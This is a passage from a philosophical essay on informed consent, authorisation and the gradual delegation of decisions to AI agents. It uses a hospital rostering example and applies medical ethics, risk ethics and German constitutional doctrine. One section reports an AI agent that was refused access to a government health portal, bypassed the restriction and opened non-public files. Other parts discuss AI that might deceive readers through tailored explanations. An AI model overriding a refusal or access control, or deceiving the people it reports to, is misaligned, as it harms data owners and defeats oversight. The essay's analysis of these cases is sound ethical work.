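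This is a problem for anyone who relies on withdrawal as a safeguard, because a person who doesn't notice the harm has no reason to withdraw. But the evidence is limited. The ratings come from users who chose to give them, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. The researchers also looked at single conversations, so they couldn't follow what happened to people afterwards. Over 95% of the AI's classifications were within one level of human ones on a four-level scale, but this test is lenient, because a classifier that labelled every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

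Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and they accept that the ratings could reflect a robust wish to defer. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) go further and argue that outside help can be part of making an autonomous decision. People who buy a house consult websites, relatives and lawyers, and nobody thinks this makes the decision less their own. Allen and colleagues propose that patients discuss a treatment with an AI system that helps them work out what they value. A physician would then review a report of the conversation, fill any gaps and obtain the final consent.

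A nurse could use a similar system to decide whether to withdraw. But the hospital should not use the rostering agents for this, because their own authority would be at stake. The physician's part in the proposal is important too, because the nurse would need a person who could look at the conversation and notice if the system had steered her.

### Selling oneself into slavery

Someone who knows all this might still want to give consent that she can never withdraw. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill took the extreme case and argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery, because freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free." Mill thought that society should normally let people make their own choices, out of respect for their liberty. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of that liberty, so respect for it is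 no longer a reason to let him make this choice.

Mill added that when a person stays in a situation voluntarily, we have some reason to presume that it suits him. A slave can't leave, so his staying no longer supports that presumption. The hospital group at step 5 is in a milder version of this position, because it could leave but would lose so much that leaving would be irrational.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick took the opposite view, that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. On this view, a person who owns her life may give it away, and a state that forbids this treats her like a child. Mill's argument can also seem to rule out ordinary commitments, such as enlisting in the army for years or signing a 30-year mortgage. A promise would be useless if people could drop it whenever they liked.

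Those commitments have limits, though. The soldier's service ends, and the borrower owes money but can still decide where to work and whom to marry. Mill himself thought people should keep some freedom to withdraw from almost any agreement except contracts about money. People also have good reason to bind themselves when they can predict that their judgement will fail. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, and they untied him once the ship had passed. Unlike Ulysses, a hospital that gave up its power to take decisions back would not know the danger, the remedy or when the danger would end. Its board would also be giving up protection that belongs partly to staff and patients, and even Nozick's argument covers only what people do with their own lives.

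### Patients who cannot leave, and patients who cannot stay

In a few areas of medicine, people can't fully withdraw. One is xenotransplantation, in which surgeons give a patient an organ from an animal, usually a pig. The organ could carry an infection that spreads to other people, possibly years later. American public health guidelines from 2001 therefore call for lifelong monitoring of recipients, but research rules normally let volunteers leave a study at any time. The bioethicists Monique Spillman and Robert Sade (2007) argued that recipients in xenotransplantation trials should have to waive the right to withdraw.

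The waiver is easier to defend than a slavery contract because it protects other people from an epidemic, and doctors can describe in advance what they will ask for, such as regular tests and blood samples. But enforcing it would be hard, since that would mean forcing somebody to give blood decades after the operation. A waiver for the hospital's agents would be harder to defend, because it would protect nobody from infection and the group couldn't say what staff were agreeing to put up with.

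Brain implants show the opposite problem, where someone wants to continue but cannot. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant made by the company NeuroVista that warned her when a seizure was likely. She came to regard the device as part of herself. When the company ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she tried to buy it. Her right to leave the trial did not protect her from losing something she had come to need by taking part.

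The hospital similarly depends on its supplier. If the supplier closes at step 5, the group incurs the exit cost even if it wants to stay. It ends up at −5 without a fallback and at −1 with one, so the fallback is worth 4 units instead of 1.5.

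## Who has to agree when everyone is affected

The hospital nurse could say yes or no to step 1, and the volunteers in the implant trial could refuse to join. Many people affected by a large delegation never get that chance. They don't work for the delegating organisation or use its systems, and may not know the systems exist. Medical consent wasn't designed for them, because a patient decides only about her own treatment.

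### An agent in a government portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. One of its agents requested information from the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the portal denied the request, and the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files. Officials believe it accessed no personal medical information, since the portal holds aggregated statistics.

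OpenAI learned of the breach in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a general email inbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay, and that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend."

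Even if everyone at OpenAI had agreed to this training, only the Australian authorities could have given the agent permission to open those files, and the portal had already denied the agent access. The authorities may have suffered no further harm, but the agent overrode a refusal, much as Lugenbuhl's surgeon did when he left out the mesh. OpenAI's lack of intent affects how much we should blame it, but the agent still lacked permission.

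The patients behind the statistics are in a different position. Suppose an agent had altered the figures and the government had closed a clinic as a result. Patients would have suffered from a delegation they had no part in. OpenAI could not have asked for their consent beforehand, because it didn't know that the agent would break into the portal. It could only have asked all Australians about every training run, and if each of them had to agree, any one of them could have stopped any run.

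### The veto problem

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent doesn't transfer well from medicine to engineering, land use or business. One of his reasons is that it gives each affected person a veto. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, informed consent lets a single non-expert, the patient, overrule the experts. This does little harm to others, because she blocks only her own treatment. Under the same rule, one neighbour could block a chemical plant that a whole region needs.

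Even with overwhelming support, a large group would be unlikely to agree unanimously. If each person independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all *n* of them agree is 0.999 to the power *n*. For 1,000 people that is 37%, and for a town of 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000.

*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, predicts that requiring everyone affected to agree would create a "society of stalemates" in which everyone is worse off. Exempting small risks would require a limit on what counts as small. Most people accept a driver who has one chance in a billion of running someone over but not one who has one chance in ten, and nobody has found a credible way to say where between the two the limit lies. It also seems wrong to set one without considering the benefits.

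A veto can also harm people who were never asked for their consent. If one patient could stop the hospital group from using its agents, other patients might have to put up with badly staffed wards.

Hansson also points out that planners often can't identify everyone a project will affect. His main objection, though, is that people asked for consent can only accept or reject a proposal somebody else has finished, and have no part in working out the alternatives. Patients might want agents to order supplies and people to decide on night shifts, but they can't say so if they are asked only whether they accept the group's plan.

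In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) argues that patients rarely dispute the aim of medicine, while people often dispute the aim of a technology. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers." Asveld therefore recommends a more extensive consent procedure for technology than for medicine, but one that gives each individual less authority over the decision.

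Hansson accepts that consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual employees and customers. The hospital group can therefore ask the nurse to consent to her own working conditions, but it needs another way to justify the risk to everyone else.

### Compensation, majorities and fair systems

One alternative is to let a project go ahead if those who gain compensate those who lose. This works best for losses that people can measure, such as a fall in house prices. Nozick noted that people fear some harms even when they know they will be fully compensated, and that fear is itself a harm. Some people would also refuse any payment, and if the project needs their agreement, they can still block it. With AI agents, people also can't agree in advance on a price for a loss that nobody has thought of.

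A second alternative is a majority vote, which removes the veto but can approve a project that does more harm than good. Suppose 600 residents gain 1 unit each and 400 lose 5 units each. If everyone votes in their own interest, the project passes 600 to 400, although the town loses 1,400 units overall. A duty to compensate the losers would stop it, because the winners would gain only 600 units and owe 2,000.

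Supporters of majority voting can reply that it pools what people know. By the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter if voters decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority in a group of 101 is right just 2% of the time. Under deep uncertainty, voters may not do better than chance, and they don't decide independently if they all ask the same AI system for advice.

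Under Hansson's own proposal, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. In road traffic, for example, drivers endanger one another, but they all get to travel. The proposal is a compromise between two principles in *Risk Ethics*. Under the collectivist principle, a risk to one person is acceptable whenever somebody gains more from it, which neglects her rights. Under the individualist principle, it is acceptable only if she herself gains more, which lets minorities block progress.

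Under Hansson's test, a patient might have no complaint about agents whose rosters occasionally leave a shift short if the same agents also get her treated sooner. A cleaner whose hours get worse, and who uses a different hospital, would have a complaint. The test is harder to meet for the most advanced AI, because someone who can't afford to use it would still suffer in a global catastrophe.

Another approach is to ask what people would agree to under ideal conditions, as the philosopher John Rawls did for the basic rules of society. Bostrom's calculation about superintelligence is similar. But according to *Risk Ethics*, none of the ideal situations philosophers have constructed makes risks easier to judge or removes disputes about values. Hypothetical consent also doesn't give permission, just as what a reasonable patient would choose doesn't.

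### New technology as a social experiment

Regulators make a drug company run trials for years before it can sell a new cancer drug, but Apple could sell the iPhone without any comparable study of how it would change people's lives. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) treats the introduction of experimental technologies as an experiment on society. He calls a technology experimental if we have too little experience of operating it to assess its benefits and risks. A bridge of a familiar design isn't experimental. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but we have learned little from fifty years of experience about storing waste for 10,000 years.

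Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it easily. The hospital group is in this position at step 5, where the harm is visible but leaving costs more than staying. Better forecasts help early on, but they always miss something. Van de Poel therefore recommends introducing a technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting.

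Van de Poel doubts that individual consent can justify such experiments, partly because it gives each person a veto and partly because the information a rational person would need may not exist. The engineering ethics writers Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure to the risk. Van de Poel asks whether that group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity may be too strict, but it is doubtful that a majority's agreement would still count as informed consent.

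Instead, he looked for the principles behind consent. He sorted the rules in three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule) by the moral principle each serves, and adapted them into 16 conditions for new technologies. The table groups the conditions by purpose and adds examples from the hospital.

| Purpose | Van de Poel's conditions | What the hospital group might do |
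|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Learn by other reasonable means first; monitor; be able and willing to stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; avoid lock-in; protect resilience | Test the agents on past months, then on one ward, and keep managers in practice |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits | Aim for better-staffed wards as well as lower costs |
| Make responsibility clear | Settle who runs, monitors, adapts and stops the experiment | Name the person who can switch the agents off |
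| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; give people influence; let them withdraw | Ask an elected health authority for approval and give patients seats on the review committee |
| Be just | Protect vulnerable people; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | Leave intensive care out at first and compensate injured patients |

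Approval by a democratic body replaces individual consent. Van de Poel recognises that a majority might use this approval to sacrifice a few people for everyone else, so he adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice. Because stronger moral reasons can override any condition on his list, he doesn't offer it as a checklist.

The right to withdraw is the hardest of these to provide. A patient who dislikes the agents can go to another hospital, unless every hospital nearby uses them. If her withdrawal has to stop the whole experiment, she has a veto again. When everyone shares a risk, withdrawal therefore has to be collective too, which means the body that approved the experiment must still be able to end it.

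The Medicare case also failed the conditions in ways that have little to do with consent. OpenAI's monitoring didn't reveal a June breach until August. The warning arrived in a general inbox, which suggests that nobody had decided in advance who should tell whom.

### How much power a parliament can hand over

A democratic body can approve an experiment so vaguely that almost anything would count as approved. German courts developed a constitutional doctrine to deal with this problem in European integration.

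European integration has also been a step-by-step handover of decisions. In the 1950s, West Germany gave European institutions powers over coal and steel and then over a common market. Many supporters hoped that these economic ties would make political union the logical next step. Later treaties added more powers. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the Treaty of Maastricht in 1993 and the Treaty of Lisbon in 2009. It found both compatible with the constitution, but its rulings set limits on what the German parliament may agree to.

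In the Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) built on its Maastricht reasoning and based its argument on the right to vote. If parliament gives away all its important powers, citizens can still elect it, but their votes no longer decide much. Any voter may therefore challenge a treaty that would leave parliament without real power.

The court derived several requirements from this. Parliament may transfer powers by law, but the programme it agrees to must be "sufficiently precise", and it may not grant blanket powers. The European Union must not gain the power to decide its own powers (*Kompetenz-Kompetenz*). A transfer must in principle be revocable, so a member state must be free to leave. Parliament must also keep enough decision-making power of its own, particularly over criminal law, the use of force, taxes and spending, social policy, and culture and education.

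The court accepted that a law approving a treaty can only outline a programme, and that nobody can fully determine in advance how institutions will develop. This resembles Manson's view that the scope of consent is open but bounded. But the court also warned that institutions which keep widening their own powers are heading towards control over their own foundations. If the treaty lets them change their powers or voting rules without a new treaty, German legislators must take part in any decision to do so.

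The court applied this last requirement strictly. It approved the treaty but found that an accompanying German law gave parliament too little say over later changes, so Germany could not complete ratification until new rules were in force. The court also reserved the right to check whether European institutions had exceeded their powers.

Germany's parliament could not decide to join a European federal state, because joining would transfer the country's sovereignty irrevocably. The German people would have to decide that directly.

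Schönberger (2009) criticizes the judgment in *Lisbon in Karlsruhe*, saying that the court's argument has hardly ever been so much at odds with its result. A test that sounds severe but lets every treaty through may not restrain anyone. But the court did delay ratification until legislators had more control over later steps, and that is the part of the judgment most relevant to a delegation path.

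### Could the test apply to AI?

The judgments concern public powers that Germany transfers to international institutions, so they don't govern a ministry that buys AI agents, but their reasoning can still be useful outside that setting. A law that allowed a welfare agency to "use AI wherever it improves the service" would be a blanket empowerment. A more precise law might let AI agents calculate housing benefit by a published formula, require an official to decide every refusal, and expire after three years unless parliament renews it.

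The agents also must not decide which other tasks they take on. Zhang and Zhang's ceiling, which only a new grant from the user can raise, is a technical version of the ban on *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. The hospital group effectively breaks this rule at step 5 if it adopts the agents' targets without judging them independently, because those targets help decide whether the agents are given more tasks.

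The court's point about revocability concerned a legal right to leave, which may be of little use if leaving is difficult or expensive.

Similarly, precise wording may not prevent a transfer of power that happens in practice. Judges can compare a European regulation with the treaty to see whether the Union has exceeded its powers. But if an official signs 300 refusals a day without reading them, the agents are making the decisions, even though the law hasn't changed and her name is on every letter. To detect this, a court would need evidence of practice, such as how often officials change an agent's proposal and how long they spend on each case. The court's concern that parliament should keep real influence, not just formal existence, could support such a check.

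The doctrine is less useful when private companies delegate decisions to AI, because no parliament transfers anything to them. A legislature's failure to forbid something is poor evidence that anyone approved it, since legislators may not have considered the matter.

If building superintelligence were irreversible, the court's reasoning would suggest that a parliament shouldn't approve it without asking the people directly. But voters in one country could not consent for people elsewhere, who would share the risk.

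### Opinion, authorisation and consent

Debates about advanced AI often confuse opinion, authorisation and consent, which are easy to distinguish in the hospital's case. A nurse gives an opinion when she says in a survey that the agents are a good idea. A board authorises the agents when it votes to use them, if it has the power to do so, even if the nurse disagrees. The nurse consents when she agrees to let the agents decide her shifts, which she can do without thinking they are a good idea.

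In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, launched a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute's launch announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, criticises companies for going ahead without "broad public consent".

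Buy-in could mean steady support in polls, which is only opinion, or a referendum or vote in parliament, which is authorisation. Neither would amount to the personal consent of everyone affected, and requiring that would again give each person a veto. Häggström's proposal that voters decide, in elections where AI risk is a central issue, is clearer because it specifies a procedure.

On 22 October, the Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. The signatories are varied, but they chose to sign, speak only for themselves, and make up about one in 160,000 of the world's eight billion people.

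The organisers' polling is more informative about people who didn't sign. According to figures that a reader posted in the forum thread *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), 64% felt that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, while 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, presents the 64% as agreement with the Statement, but the Statement also requires public support. Someone might want proof of safety and be happy to let scientists judge it without requiring the public to agree.

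An organisation that wants a ban commissioned the poll, and the order and wording of questions can affect the answers. "Proven safe" is also an attractive condition for anyone who hasn't considered what the proof would involve or how long it might take. Respondents might answer differently if the question mentioned the people who could die of curable diseases in the meantime, a consequence of delay that Bostrom stresses.

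A poll can still count against a claim that the public has already agreed. If only 5% support the present course, a developer can't plausibly say that people have accepted it by using chatbots or by not protesting. But a poll can't give the developer permission, because respondents aren't permitting anything when they answer and don't speak for anyone else. If the poll had found 95% support, the developer would have good evidence of popularity and would still need authorisation from somebody entitled to give it.

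An elected leader can have the authority to make a decision without having the consent of everyone it affects. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies asked for a slower pace, and President Trump rejected new rules. His office gives him authority over some American policy, but he can't consent on behalf of an Australian patient, or even of an American who voted for him. A fair political process can at most give those who disagree a reason to accept the decision for now and a chance to reverse it later.

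### Children and future people

Young children can't give valid consent to most large decisions, so in medicine their parents usually decide for them. But parents' authority over their own child's treatment doesn't obviously extend to risks for a whole generation. A vote among adults would also leave children out, although they have the most years at stake. In Bostrom's discounted model, an early launch was a much worse bet for the young than for the old.

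People who don't exist yet can neither agree nor refuse. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) examines the claim that changes to inherited DNA need the consent, or presumed consent, of later generations. He finds the debate philosophically confused and concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. If he is right, the same probably holds for handing decisions to AI. Planners couldn't then defend a handover by saying that future people would thank them, though the lack of future people's consent wouldn't be enough for critics to condemn it either.

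Future people still have interests, and a decision can harm them or treat them unfairly. Requiring that a transfer of power be revocable protects them better than presuming their consent, because it lets them decide for themselves. At the hospital, nurses who haven't been born yet could reject the agents, as long as someone can still teach them to build a roster.

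## What a disclosure would have to contain

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that living adults are no better able than future people to consent to advanced AI. In *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, an article from 2023, he says that the companies behind chatbots are "running an experiment on 8 billion people" and that nobody agreed to it. In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he says that asking people for consent would not help, because "even if they want to give you consent, they can't." He thinks they don't understand enough for their consent to be informed.

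His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A person can validly consent to something only if she understands what she is agreeing to.
2. Nobody can predict what advanced AI will do or fully explain how it reaches its decisions.
3. So nobody understands what she would be agreeing to if she agreed to its development.
4. So nobody can validly consent to it.
5. Its development affects everyone.
6. So developing it is an experiment on people who have not consented and cannot.

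### How much a person has to understand

The first premise is too strong, since volunteers can validly consent to drug trials whose results nobody can predict. The question is which kinds of ignorance make consent invalid.

Dougherty compares two patients whose researchers give them radium enemas. In 1900, one researcher tells his patient about every risk he knows, but nobody has yet discovered the dangers of radioactivity. In 2000, the other researcher knows the dangers and doesn't mention them. Only the second patient can say that the researcher's silence invalidated his consent. AI developers fall between the two researchers. They can't name dangers that nobody has discovered, but they have good reason to expect some, and they can say so.

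A general warning may leave people knowing too little. Dougherty considers a novice diver who doesn't know that deep water puts the body under pressure, and so can't know the particular risks of that pressure. He thinks people can accept risks they don't grasp as long as they know that bad outcomes exist and roughly how likely and serious they are. But someone who doesn't know the rough size of the main risks and benefits, or what the alternatives are, can't make up for it by saying that she accepts the risk anyway.

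A weaker premise is therefore more plausible. To consent, a person needs to know roughly what kind of thing she is permitting, how much is at stake and what else she could choose. A nurse can know all this about an agent that drafts rosters, but it is much harder to know about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a person can. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, says that the engineers he talks to usually put the chance of AGI killing everyone at between 1% and 20%, while Yampolskiy puts it above 99.99%. Somebody who hears both figures knows how bad the worst outcome is but not how likely it is. So even the weaker premise supports Yampolskiy's conclusion about AGI, the case that worries him most.

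### What nobody can explain or predict

Yampolskiy (2019) defends part of the second premise in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a lender's AI system weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. If it explains a refusal by citing the two most important, it leaves out 98 others that also contributed and might have changed the result, but the applicant would learn nothing useful from a list of all hundred with their weights.

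He adds an argument from mathematics. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model without losing anything relevant, so it is a form of compression, and no method can compress everything. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,023 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one string of ten has no shorter version of its own. Some possible decisions therefore have no short and complete explanation, though these may not include the decisions people care about. A system could also restrict itself to decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy objects that these would not always be the best decisions, but hospital staff might be happy with slightly worse rosters that their managers can understand.

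Consent doesn't require complete explanations. Yampolskiy points out that people are "black boxes" too and can't explain how they recognise a face. Patients consent to surgery without a theory of how the surgeon's judgement works, but they need to know what he may do to them. A traveller whose agent pays with a capped card knows the most she can lose on the card, even if nobody can explain why the agent chose a particular flight.

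Yampolskiy's claim about prediction is more damaging, because a cap helps only if the system can't get round it. In a September 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he accepts that people can test a narrow tool such as a flight scheduler, for instance by checking that it never books a departure after the date of arrival. But he says nobody knows what to test in a system that can invent new physics. He would therefore keep narrow tools and permanently ban general superintelligence. His argument doesn't apply to the hospital's rostering agents at step 1, but it applies more and more as they take on other kinds of work.

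Fridman replies that AI improves gradually enough for people to learn about the next system from the last one. Yampolskiy answers that developers find out what a model can do only after training it. Recent events partly support both. OpenAI's tests caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, but another of the company's agents had already entered the Medicare portal during training.

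### Eight things to disclose

At step 1, the hospital group's delegation is narrow enough for staff to consent to it, provided that they learn more than the fact that agents will draft the rosters. The disclosure should contain eight things:

1. *What the group is delegating now, and how this compares with the present arrangement.* Consent covers an act under a description, so staff need an accurate one.
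2. *Which later steps this one makes likely.* Without this, staff can compare only neighbouring steps, like the self-torturer.
3. *What is unknown, sorted by grade of ignorance.* Staff should see measured odds separately from possibilities without odds. They should also learn that the list may be incomplete and how hard anyone has looked for what is missing, which the standard warning about unforeseeable risks leaves out.
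4. *What the group will not delegate without asking again.* A limit on what agents may do protects people even when nobody can predict what the agents would do without it.
5. *Which observable events will make the group ask again.* It should choose these in advance, because people get used to trouble. Yampolskiy compares AI accidents to vaccines: after a small one, people notice that they are still here and carry on.
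6. *What it would cost to go back, now and later.* A right to withdraw is worth less if using it becomes ruinous.
7. *Who gains if staff accept.* People can then judge how far to trust the rest of the disclosure.
8. *Who oversees the agents, and whether anyone may delegate that role.* Yampolskiy worries that people who find a system right time after time will stop checking it. If the overseers do this, the other promises lose much of their value.

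### A disclosure for step 1

With invented figures, the hospital group's notice might read as follows:

> From 1 March, AI agents will draft your ward's rosters. Your manager will read every draft, correct it and issue the roster. The agents may do nothing else unless we ask you again. If the drafts are good, we will probably ask to let the agents issue rosters, and perhaps hire staff. We have not decided where to stop. In tests on past months, one draft in 200 left a shift short, compared with one in 150 of managers' own rosters. Managers may stop checking drafts or forget how to build a roster, but we can't say how likely that is. There may also be problems nobody has thought of. Two outside experts spent three weeks looking for them. We will ask you again if managers change fewer than one draft in 50 over three months, or if we change supplier. Returning to handmade rosters would take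 two weeks now and perhaps six months in three years' time. We will publish a new estimate every year. The group expects to save 1% of its staffing costs. The supplier earns more if we use more agents. Two nurses, a manager and an outside auditor will oversee this, and no AI agent may take over their work. If you refuse, your manager will plan your shifts by hand, and your job and pay will not change.

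### What would have changed at steps 3 and 5

Suppose staff accept this notice and later also agree to let the agents issue rosters. When the group reaches step 3, it can't treat hiring and buying as part of rostering, because staff have permitted nothing beyond the rosters. It has to ask again and publish a new estimate of how long it would take to go back. If the estimate has risen from two weeks to four months, staff can agree on condition that managers build one roster a month by hand.

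The notice doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the earlier numerical example, step 2 was the best place to stop, but none of the joint loss had appeared when the group chose step 3. Well-informed staff might have wrongly accepted that step, but they would have had a chance to refuse it and keep the net gain of 2 units.

At step 1, perhaps nobody had imagined that the agents would come to propose the targets, so a list of forbidden steps could easily have left out step 5. The notice still excludes step 5, because it permits only drafting. Listing what is permitted therefore excludes later steps even if nobody foresees them.

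The visible figures would still have favoured step 5. But the group had said that no agent would take over the overseers' work, which includes deciding what counts as success. This would have given staff a reason to refuse, independent of the agents' figures. If they had refused, the group's net value would have stayed at 0 instead of falling to −2.5.

### Objections to relying on disclosure

A nurse may not read even a notice this short. She also has a bank, a landlord and perhaps a child at school, and if 50 organisations each sent her 200 words a year, she would have 10,000 words to read. Yampolskiy says of the terms that software users accept with a click, "Nobody reads." Dougherty thinks that people who choose not to read terms of a reasonable length are responsible for their own ignorance, so their consent can still be valid. That argument covers a one-page notice but not a forty-page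 one. It also doesn't cover a nurse who tries to understand the notice and says she can't, because the group should then talk it through with her. Even if every notice were short and explained on request, she would still have 50 to read. A union could read them for its members and warn them about unusual terms, though its advice would not count as their consent.

An employer might also welcome the notice as a way to blame the nurse who signed it for whatever happens next. But in Dougherty's example of the waste site, officials owe the people who walk across it more than a warning sign. They also need a good reason for digging up the waste and must take reasonable steps to make the site safer. The hospital group likewise has to test its agents and limit the damage they can do, whatever staff have signed. Yampolskiy points out that makers of cars and drugs have to show that their products are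 safe, while AI companies leave others to show the danger. The group should therefore keep waivers out of the notice and compensate people who suffer harm even if they agreed to the drafting. Dougherty also values disclosure because it makes professionals easier to hold accountable, and on this view the notice should bind the group more than the nurse.

By step 3, the group may be tempted to let its agents write the next notice. Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI could tailor its explanations to each reader's mental capacity and exploit that reader's limits. In the Fridman interview, he adds that people might understand the same explanation differently and that only some of them might be deceived. He presents this as a danger of future systems and doesn't report a test of it, but the supplier already has a conflict of interest if it earns more from each new use.

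The group can reduce this danger by having someone with no stake in the result write the notice, and by giving everyone the same text so that staff can compare what they understood. The figures should come from records the agents don't keep. A second AI system could check the first, but Yampolskiy points out that software used to verify other software needs verifying too. All these safeguards get weaker with each step, because by step 5 there may be few records the agents didn't help produce.

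Better wording doesn't help a nurse who will lose her job if she refuses. Dougherty argues that a threat can invalidate consent even when it comes from a third party and the person asking can't prevent it. So a ward manager who asks politely doesn't get valid consent if the group's owners have threatened to dismiss anyone who says no. The auditor could check whether nurses who refused later lost shifts or promotions. If nurses can't refuse, the group should admit that the new system is an instruction and justify it on grounds other than consent.

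Consent is harder to judge when competition would bankrupt a hospital that didn't use agents, because staff may feel they have no choice even though nobody has threatened them. Yampolskiy expects people to demand that AI take control of important systems once it gets better results. On Miller and Wertheimer's account, having no decent alternative doesn't by itself invalidate consent, so a nurse at such a hospital could still give valid consent.

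A refusal can matter even when an acceptance would be invalid. Dougherty imagines someone too drunk to consent to medicine for his nausea. The staff might be allowed to give it to him for his health if he asks, but that doesn't mean they may force it on him if he refuses. Likewise, if many nurses reject the agents after reading a confusing notice, the group shouldn't dismiss their refusal on the grounds that they were badly informed.

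### When consent is the wrong test

Yampolskiy's view that no disclosure is enough applies best to general superintelligence. Its developers could not honestly complete the eight-part notice, because they could not promise an enforceable limit or a way to reverse the decision, or name an overseer able to follow what the system was doing. But justifying a ban also requires the premise that nobody may impose such a risk without consent. Governments impose smaller risks on people without asking each of them, and by Bostrom's figures, many people would die during a delay.

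Yampolskiy's conditions for resuming development suggest he cares more about safety than consent. He tells Fridman that developers should pause until they have certain safety capabilities, and that they could go ahead if they ever acquired them. He doesn't say they would then need anyone's consent. He could reply that the capabilities he wants include explaining and predicting the system, which would make informed consent easier. Even so, his case for a ban seems to rest mainly on the size of the danger.

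The second position is that people can consent to a framework, as biobank donors do, if the organisation asks again when the framework changes. This works well for the hospital's staff at the early steps, since the group knows who the staff are, can limit the agents and can still go back. It works badly once the overseers depend on the agents or leaving would be harder than staying. The group can still ask for consent again, but refusing may no longer be practical.

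A third position gives up on consent as the test. Manson and O'Neill don't reject consent, but their view that it is a form of communication supports part of the case for this position. If they are right, delivering a notice is not enough, and people need some other protection when nobody knows what there is to understand.

Duties of loyalty and care could protect people who haven't consented to a decision. A trustee who manages money for a young child doesn't need the child's consent to each investment, but she has to act in the child's interests, avoid profiting at the child's expense and take proper care. A hospital group choosing an AI rostering system could accept similar duties towards its patients. It would then have to reject a system that saved money by making intensive care less safe, even if every nurse had agreed to it.

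Dougherty's case of a trapped refugee shows why such duties are needed. Mortar fire has damaged a shelter, and a medic who shares no language with the refugee has three options. She can move him now, with a 50% risk of paralysis. She can wait for engineers who could free him safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter will collapse first and kill him. Or she can prop up the shelter with a beam that will crush his foot. She suggests through gestures that she move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty thinks this isn't valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know the risk or the alternatives. The medic has to do what is best for him, which probably depends on his values as well as his health.

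The same reasoning applies to unconscious patients and young children, who can't give informed consent to the hospital's agents. But the medic has only one person's interests to consider, while the hospital group has duties to both nurses and patients, and loyalty doesn't settle what to do when their interests conflict. A conscientious trustee can also be badly wrong when nobody knows the odds.

Weighing expected benefit works better for some conflicts, particularly when there are many similar cases and reliable records. If one in 150 of the managers' rosters leaves a shift short, compared with one in 200 of the agents' drafts, then over 30,000 rosters the managers will leave about 200 shifts short and the agents about 150. That is a good reason to prefer the drafts, and asking every patient would add little. The approach works much less well for superintelligence, where the figures are guesses,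 and wherever large benefits to some people could hide serious harm to others.

The hospital group may need more than one of these approaches at once. Suppose nurses refuse to let the agents hire staff, but an emergency department will close unless the agents start hiring this week. The group has promised to respect the refusal, but it also owes care to patients. If it breaks its promise whenever it calculates that this would be better, staff have no reason to trust the next notice. It could avoid some of this conflict by stating in the first notice what counts as an emergency, who may declare one and how many days the agents may keep hiring.
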